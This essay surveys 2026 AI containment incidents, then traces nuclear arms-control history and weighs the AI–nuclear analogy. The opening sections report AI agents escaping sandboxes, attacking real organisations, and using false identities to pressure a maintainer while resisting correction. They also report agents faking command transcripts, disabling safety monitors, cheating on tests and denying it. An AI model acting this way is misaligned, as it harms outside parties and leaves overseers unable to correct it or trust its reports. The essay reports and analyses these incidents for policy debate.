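Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after the Hugging Face breach and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives these figures and reports that Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests for both Meta and Google. Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A mistake by one contractor can therefore defeat containment at more than one company.

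AISI had a similar failure, although its agents did not have to escape, because the institute had given them internet access during a cyber test to match the tools a real attacker would have. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

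Anthropic's three breaches work out to about one per 47,000 runs, far below AISI's 8%. This is some evidence that isolation works when engineers set it up properly. But the models and tasks were also different, and many of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no reason or opportunity to reach a real system.

In one of AISI's tests that summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it very difficult to redirect the model once the attack had begun, the Associated Press reports. Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people did not reliably stop it. This is a worse sign than the escape, because people who want to correct a system usually start by telling it to stop. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

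In October another research company, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them repeatedly never to give up. It said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On 20 October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the mathematics test in the task. When Epoch AI investigated, it recorded 36,411 requests to a decoy in three hours and more than 200 attempts to reach confidential test records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Epoch AI could not confirm which model was responsible. Because Trajectory Labs had asked for persistence and had not isolated the agents, the incident is better evidence about the effect of its instructions than about Google's guardrails.

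The incident on 20 September that led to OpenAI's second pause was an early test of the repairs it had made after July. A research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. Isolation had failed again, but this time monitoring was on, and another model acting as a monitor detected the breach, The Insider reports. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

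The two OpenAI incidents come closest to a comparison of containment with and without monitoring. In July the agents were active for more than a week before OpenAI understood what they had done, while in September people were looking at an alert within about 20 minutes. The comparison overstates the benefit of monitoring, because the September incident involved one model with limited access, a much easier problem than July's 1,200 agents working together, but the improvement is still large.

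### Alignment and monitoring

OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors, and AISI's tests of AI systems before release have also revealed problems with monitoring. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents also tried to alter the record of their own actions. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another, so the transcript showed false results. Greenblatt describes all of these cases as small tests that were easy to notice. He found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and they did not manage to edit the original transcripts. But monitors rely on such records, so if a later model could falsify them well,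 its overseers would have no reliable record of what it had done.

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work earlier that month. One of them used Astra, the model that had never bypassed an automatic reviewer in OpenAI's tests, so its perfect score on that safeguard evidently did not carry over to another safeguard in ordinary work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to look for reasons to avoid being watched.

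Cheating is common across the industry. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked, so a company cannot rely on asking a model what it did. METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

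Testing before release did prevent one model from reaching the public. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was much better at completing tasks but worse at staying within its authority, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The Associated Press quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "We have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment." The decision supports her claim, since OpenAI gave up a more capable product. But the case also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next even when a company is trying to improve it. OpenAI had already built the model and used it internally before discovering the problem.

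### Ordinary faults and growing ability

Most of the containment failures began with mistakes that engineers know how to avoid. In several of them, however, the mistake did harm only because the model could exploit it.

| Case | Ordinary fault | What depended on the model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Impossible tasks, monitors not running, missed warnings | Finding unknown flaws and dividing work among hundreds of agents |
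| Google's three companies, May 2026 | A test that could reach real companies | Little, since the model guessed or found passwords |
| AISI's cyber tests, summer 2026 | Internet access with too few controls | Sustained action against real people |
| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | A configuration error | Finding and using the error |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Practice tasks on live web pages | Almost nothing |

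The last case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it filled in a form about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the message as spam. Better task design would prevent this however capable the model was.

By contrast, a recent AISI test shows how quickly the most dangerous ability is growing. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

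AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result does not measure the guardrails on either product. It also overstates, in some ways, what the models could do to a real organisation. Nobody was defending the network, one important protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real networks are usually larger and use cloud services. But AISI regards the result as a lower bound, because more money, better tools or a human partner could improve it. A sandbox that would have contained Sol might not contain Astra, even if its engineers made no new mistakes.

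The number of incidents is weaker evidence of a trend. Companies disclosed most of them between July and October, but several had happened in May and June and were discovered only because the Hugging Face breach prompted people to look. A rise in disclosures may reflect better monitoring. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident in the same months, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for the industry.

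Ability alone also doesn't explain the worst case. The internal model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Part of the difference could be that OpenAI ran fewer Sol agents. But OpenAI found that probing the test environment and communicating without authorisation had become more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had reinforced the probing. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Engineers can treat this as a faulty reward to correct, while people who expect guardrails to fail can point out that OpenAI unintentionally trained the behaviour in and recognised its importance two months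 later.

### Results that would change minds

People who expect guardrails to fail predict that a sufficiently capable system will behave well until it can resist successfully. Nothing in the 2026 record tests this directly. The agents of that year misbehaved early and clumsily, and wrote down what they were doing. This is some evidence against the fear that disaster will come without warning, but not against the fear that warnings will stop once models can hide their reasoning and recognise tests. The clearest evidence for the second fear would be a model that passed its safety tests and was later found to have concealed sabotage in real use.

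OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders look for something close to this. In November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
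- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If models made *k* attempts and monitors caught each with probability *d*, independently, the chance that monitors would miss them all is (1 − *d*)^*k*. With three attempts, that chance is 0.1% if *d* is 90% and 51% if *d* is 20%, so a clean record would be good evidence that nothing had happened in the first case but very weak evidence in the second. AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor therefore makes every reassuring count of incidents weaker evidence, including the counts companies publish.

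Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but it may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. If Apollo confirmed all four claims, and other evaluators did the same for several increasingly capable models, the case for engineered control would be much stronger. Evidence that training rewarded subversion, or that monitors could not detect it, would weaken that case even without another breach.

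A serious breach would weaken the engineers' case most if the commercial safeguards, isolation and monitoring were all working as designed. No public incident of 2026 fits that description. The September failure comes closest, and in that case the monitor worked. If monitors keep raising alerts in time as models get stronger, and each round of repairs reduces the damage, the companies will have a record like the one that made aircraft safer. They do not have it yet, because a few months and one or two repaired failures are too little to establish a rate.

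People who see AI as a normal technology think the important test is what happens outside the AI companies. If hospitals, banks and power grids suffer little more damage than usual once open models match Astra's cyber skills, Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence for relying on downstream defences. Widespread damage would be evidence against their view, even if every guardrail at OpenAI and Anthropic had worked.

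## How governments tried to control nuclear weapons after 1945

In November 1945, three months after the atomic bomb was first used, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on such weapons and that no adequate military defence against them was possible. They concluded, much as Bengio has about AI, that no country could manage the bomb alone. Secrecy could delay other countries' bombs but not prevent them, because physicists around the world already knew the basic science.

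Some scientists had wanted to negotiate before the bomb existed. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control. Bohr believed he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created the next month. The United States then needed a plan to present to the commission.

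### Why inspectors would not be enough

The State Department asked five consultants for a plan. They included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants started from the popular idea of outlawing atomic bombs and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, but after seven weeks of study they unanimously rejected that approach.

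The consultants' main reason was that peaceful and military work use the same plants. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. If a treaty let nations run such reactors for power alone, the only difference between a legal reactor and an illegal one would be what its owner did with the plutonium. Inspectors would have to notice small diversions of plutonium in a large industry. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments.

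They also doubted that such an inspectorate could find good staff. Able scientists would not want a career of auditing, and inspectors who did no research might fail to recognise a factory built to a new design. Foreign inspectors who questioned engineers and kept track of physicists would cause resentment in any country, including the United States. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating would also have a reason to cheat first.

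The consultants therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, separation plants and reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations could still use radioactive materials in medicine and operate small research reactors under licence. The consultants thought this was manageable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits of it occur only in special geological conditions.

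International ownership would also make violations easier to recognise. Suppose nations ran 100 uranium mines and one secretly supplied a bomb programme. If inspectors caught 80% of cheats and wrongly suspected 5% of honest mines, they would raise an average of 0.8 true alarms and 4.95 false ones, so about 14% of alarms would be genuine. Other governments would hesitate to act on such weak evidence. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for.

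The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, so the consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would then be a clear warning that gave the other countries time to respond. This would have protected them against a surprise attack, but it would not have prevented an arms race after a seizure.

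Part of the warning time depended on denaturing, or mixing bomb material with another form of the same element so that it still worked as reactor fuel but not as an explosive. The consultants estimated that turning the denatured fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs might take two or three years. Doubts arose at once, and a State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had gathered leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative idea that history has not borne out. It has worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Most power reactors today use uranium too dilute for a bomb, although a country with an enrichment plant can concentrate it.

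The United States would have given up its monopoly in stages, starting with scientific information and ending with the bombs. The consultants did not specify when the country would stop making bombs. They argued that the plan carried little risk, because the monopoly would end within five to 20 years anyway, and most of the plants would still be on American soil if the plan collapsed halfway.

### What Baruch changed

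President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's work. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005), who quotes the speech, considers the plan revolutionary.

Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties. The Acheson–Lilienthal group had left penalties out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He wanted a simple majority to decide such cases, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains. He also left more mining and refining to private companies and called for an early survey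 of Soviet uranium.

The veto became the most famous dispute, but it probably mattered little in practice. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and a UN veto could not stop other countries from fighting. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made this objection at the time. Baruch's demand to remove the veto still made agreement harder, because the Soviet Union expected to lose most UN votes and Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily to the American public that he could hardly give way.

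The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards in the negotiation: the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the Soviets had. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers. If the Americans disliked what they learned, they could leave the agreement with a much better idea of what to attack.

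Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone had a reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
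|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, with a larger role for private firms | Each nation |
| When American bombs go | At a late stage, with no date | Once the controls work | Within three months |
| Who punishes violations | Left open | The UN, by majority and without a veto | Each nation under its own laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

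Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to take the first big risk. To compromise, both sides would have had to give up something of similar value at the same time, but only the United States had bombs, so there was no obvious trade.

### Deadlock at the United Nations

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood this as a refusal, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

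By then, neither side was negotiating mainly to reach an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had of one and kept negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

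The talks lasted nearly three more years. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered to accept periodic inspection of declared plants, but it still refused international ownership. Most of the commission's members thought inspection alone was inadequate, for the reasons the consultants had given. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in June 1948. The General Assembly endorsed the plan that November, but the deadlock continued. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test.

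### Whether agreement was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it would have happened even without some of its causes. One cause was a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, while inspections limited enough to protect Soviet secrets would not have reassured anyone. Stalin also did not want any foreign inspectors in the country.

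Many American officials were also lukewarm about international control. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the bomb seemed the best protection for Western Europe against the Soviet army. Some thought the bomb gave them leverage in diplomacy, and many believed they could stay ahead in any arms race. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after the attack on Hiroshima, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran made each government trust the other less.

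Zaidi and Dafoe also describe much confusion. Officials competed for control of atomic policy, and domestic legislation took up much of the time that scientists might have spent on the international plan. But Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better procedures would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status or two powers with equal arsenals.

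Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the 1970s, calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, sees it as an obvious propaganda ploy. Barton Bernstein blamed both governments, writing in 1974 that neither would take the risks the other required. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. If so, the outcome was less inevitable than Zaidi and Dafoe suggest.

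The evidence about Stalin is the strongest in this debate, because if he would have refused any plan, even a sincere American offer would have failed. But it comes partly from what Gromyko remembered long after Stalin's death, and nobody tested Stalin with an offer that made American bombs negotiable early on.

### Control at home

The United States was much more successful at controlling its own atomic industry. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, after a long fight in which most liberals wanted civilian control and most conservatives wanted a larger role for the army. The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, which took over from the army at the start of 1947 with Lilienthal as chairman.

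The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission owned all the bomb material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it, and no private company could own a power reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. Information about making weapons or bomb material was secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, whether or not that person worked for the government. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could be sentenced to death.

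The Act's secrecy cut Britain off from most atomic information, even though British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue cooperating. Most American officials, including Truman, did not know about the agreement. The cutoff unintentionally gave Britain one more reason to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952.

The commission also kept the bombs. When the armed forces asked for them in 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. In 1951, during the Korean War, he began to relax this rule by transferring a small number of complete weapons to the Air Force.

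Civilian custody worked partly because of how the bombs were made. The plutonium or uranium core was separate from the ordinary explosives that would compress it, so the commission could store the cores elsewhere. Later designs let a crew insert the core in flight. Without the core, a fire or crash could set off the explosives but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In February 1950 the crew of a failing American bomber dropped a bomb into the sea off British Columbia. The explosives detonated, but the bomb had no plutonium core. The separation also guarded against unauthorised use, because someone who stole the casing would still need the core and a trained team to assemble the weapon.

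Safety in the laboratories was much worse. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, was showing colleagues how close a plutonium core could come to a chain reaction. He was covering the core with a metal shell that reflected neutrons back into it, and using a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin threw the shell off almost at once, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died nine days later. Another physicist, Harry Daghlian, had died after an accident with the same core in August 1945.

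Nobody could have reacted in time because the chain reaction grows too fast. If each splitting nucleus causes *k* others to split on average, one split leads to *k*^*n* splits after *n* generations. The reaction dies out if *k* is 0.99, but if *k* is 1.01, one split leads to about 21,000 after 1,000 generations, which take roughly a hundred-thousandth of a second in a plutonium core. The core expands as it heats up, which stops the reaction before it becomes a nuclear explosion, but by then people nearby have already received the radiation.

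Los Alamos knew the danger from Daghlian's fatal accident, but nine months later its criticality experiments still relied on the steadiness of the experimenter's hands. After Slotin's accident, the laboratory banned doing these experiments by hand and built equipment that staff operated from about a quarter of a mile away. Their safety then no longer depended on perfect care, as it would have if the laboratory had only warned them to be more careful.

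### A small and brief monopoly

The American monopoly rested on very few bombs. The Defense Department has since declassified its count for each year:

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

Even these numbers overstate how ready the United States was, because a large crew needed about two days to assemble one of the early bombs. The increase after 1947 came partly from designs tested in the Pacific in spring 1948, which used scarce material more efficiently.

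To keep the Soviet Union from learning how many atomic bombs the United States had, the number was kept so secret that almost nobody in the American government knew it, including people who were deciding how far to rely on the bombs. In January 1946 military planners prepared a war plan that assumed 196 bombs, when there were about seven, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947.

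Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied widely:

| Who made the estimate | When | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, heads of wartime research | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| Acheson–Lilienthal consultants | March 1946 | Great change within five to 20 years |
| Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
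| CIA | 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most likely mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, three weeks before the CIA issued its last estimate of when this would happen. Groves and others had thought that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precise enough industry. They underestimated the uranium it could obtain and the help it got from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. The public was also wrong to imagine that the bomb depended on one great secret. The Americans had published a semi-technical account of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

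### Russell's argument for using the monopoly

While only the United States had atomic weapons, some people wanted it to use that advantage to force an agreement. The best known was Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher who had gone to jail for his pacifism in the First World War. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb and that two hostile superpowers would eventually go to war. Such a war would be far worse if both sides had atomic weapons. He therefore wanted the United States to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and to do so while it could still win.

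Russell mainly proposed a threat, which he hoped would succeed without fighting, although Zaidi and Dafoe quote a listener who remembered him calling for an actual attack in one speech. A threat works only if the other side believes it, so anyone who makes one has to accept some risk of having to carry it out.

Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed 10 million people, and a later war between two countries with large nuclear arsenals would kill 200 million. If the later war was certain, as Russell assumed, threatening war in 1948 would have been better even if the threat was sure to start one. If the chance of a later war was 3%, the expected loss from waiting would have been 6 million deaths, so the threat would have been worse if it had more than a 60% chance of starting a war. These numbers are invented, but they show how much Russell's conclusion depended on his confidence that a later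 war was coming. Since then, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have come close to war but have not fought one directly.

The calculation also depends on whether the United States could have won and kept the Soviet Union from trying again, which is doubtful. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were. The Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe. Several American generals and journalists favoured a preventive war anyway, but the public was tired of fighting. Zaidi and Dafoe add that officials may have felt less pressure to strike because they overestimated their lead. The same overconfidence had weakened their interest in an agreement.

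### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet test led officials to consider whether to build a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a rush to develop it. They thought it would mainly be a weapon for killing civilians and that the United States could deter an attack with the atomic bombs it already had.

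Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to promise not to develop it. They argued that such a promise might work even without inspectors, because instruments outside a country would probably detect a test. Their idea avoided the hardest problem of 1946, which was getting inspectors into Soviet territory. But it would not have stopped research before a test, and a country that secretly prepared a bomb for testing might have gained a long lead.

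Truman did not try it. On 31 January 1950 he told the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, mainly because he thought the Soviet Union could build one too. Lilienthal had serious doubts, but Acheson, by then secretary of state, favoured going ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in November 1955. By 1959 the American stockpile had passed 10,000 nuclear weapons.

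### The controls that lasted

Lasting international controls began in 1957 with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of a proposal President Eisenhower made to the UN in 1953. The agency promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Unlike the authority proposed in 1946, it does not own the mines or plants, and at first it inspected only what governments agreed to submit.

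By then the armed forces held most American bombs, including many at bases in allied countries. Newer designs had cores sealed inside, so keeping the core separate could no longer prevent unauthorized use. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks stopped anyone from arming a weapon without a code, but they spread to other weapons only gradually.

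By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, almost 25 years after Hiroshima, the United States alone had about 26,000 nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they can use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

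The treaty relies on inspecting nationally owned plants, the arrangement the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had said would fail. Iraq proved them partly right. It had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to buildings they had regularly visited. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work in countries that accept those powers.

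Nuclear weapons have spread less than the consultants would have expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspection accounts for only part of this, because American and Soviet promises to defend their allies also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

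## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

Several people building advanced AI compare it to the atomic bomb. Amodei recommends a history of the bomb project to his staff and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists. Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. These examples come from an essay that Foreign Affairs published in September 2026 and that Minval, a news site in Azerbaijan, carried in Russian. The essay argues that nuclear history can inspire AI policy but cannot serve as a template, because the nuclear record is worse than people remember and AI is harder to control.

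People who accept the comparison disagree about which year of the nuclear age AI has reached, and they recommend different policies as a result.

### Which year AI resembles

In August 1939 Szilard drafted, and Albert Einstein signed, a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany could be building them. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons in 1939 are usually thinking of superintelligence, which some leading scientists expect but nobody has built.

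That date can support two opposite policies, and Szilard tried both. He asked other physicists to keep their fission research secret, but a study that Hatz cites in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that this had limited success at best. He also wanted the American government to back the research in case Germany built a bomb first. American AI policy has followed the second course. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, to acquire advanced AI. An executive order of November 2025 compared its task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Tegmark replied to the commission that "an AGI race is a suicide race", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most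 intellectual work about as well as people.

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, writes in War on the Rocks that Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret. The Americans were racing Germany, which never came close to building a bomb. The evidence on whether China is racing the United States to build advanced AI is mixed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, cites tentative signs that the Chinese government feels no urgency to overtake the United States. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks Beijing sees no way to ease off while it is slightly behind.

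Other writers compare AI today to the bomb in the summer of 1945, when the first test showed that it worked. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by a16z, which invests in AI companies, asks readers to imagine that it is mid-1945 and they are President Truman. If AI has reached that point, the urgent tasks are to decide who may use it and to make sure that testing it won't cause a disaster, as physicists did when they calculated that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

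The late 1940s are a fitting comparison if powerful AI already exists, rivals are close behind and there are no lasting controls. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from a security research centre at Stanford University, begins with the American proposal of 1946 for UN control of atomic energy, then turns to the present: "We are now witnessing the advent of truly powerful artificial intelligence." The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* draws parallels with the same years, including "scientists warning of catastrophe, officials promising prosperity, rival powers unwilling to slow down". Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) also compares AI with the early nuclear years, which he associates with brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. This comparison favours negotiating and passing laws quickly, before rivals catch up. In 1945 and 1946 American atomic scientists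 campaigned for civilian control at home and cooperation abroad. They won civilian control within a year but never got the international agreement.

In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws his comparison from 1957, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Henry Kissinger argued then that a threat to use them risked so much destruction that nobody would believe it. Ferguson wants a strategic doctrine and arms control for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also borrows from Cold War deterrence. Policies modelled on 1957 are meant to keep rivals that are already armed from fighting, rather than to prevent a second arsenal, which was the aim in 1946.

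Much of this disagreement disappears once the speakers say which AI they mean. Superintelligence does not exist, so 1939 is the better comparison for it. AI that can break into well-protected servers does exist, and open-weight models will probably match it within months, so its situation is closer to 1946. A government could act on both comparisons by funding research on controlling superintelligence while passing laws to address the cyber skills of today's models. No single date will remain the best comparison for long. Hatz found that early studies looked mostly at the 1940s and later ones at inspections and arms treaties, and she warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

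### The missing Hiroshima

Critics object that AI has had no event like the one that made people take nuclear control seriously. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Foreign Affairs essay applies this point to the summer of 2026, when disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta alarmed Washington. The incidents they disclosed were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. According to the essay, they therefore probably cannot create the lasting political pressure that a system of oversight would need.

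The objection is a prediction about politics, and it gives no reason to think the danger is small. The history supports it only in part. After Hiroshima, governments took about five months to create a UN commission but almost 25 years to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force. The bombing caused envy as well as fear, because it showed every government that the weapon worked, and Stalin committed to building one.

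An AI disaster might have either effect, depending on its cause. If a government used AI to shut down an enemy's power grid, other governments would want the same ability. If a company's own agents shut down the grid and nobody could stop them, owning such agents would look much less attractive.

A near-miss can also lead governments to act. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. No nuclear weapon was used, but within a year the two countries had set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to stop most nuclear tests. However, Kennedy and Khrushchev had lived through the crisis themselves, while few politicians felt personally threatened by the breach at Hugging Face.

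Waiting for a single unmistakable event could also be a mistake, because the danger from AI may develop gradually. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter, the long cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. It argues that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack risks repeating the "all-or-nothing thinking" of the arms race. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) reports that experts in Silicon Valley expect AI to begin training its own successors within a couple of years. That process would also lack a single dramatic moment, and people might notice its importance only after it was well under way.

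### When a lesson carries over

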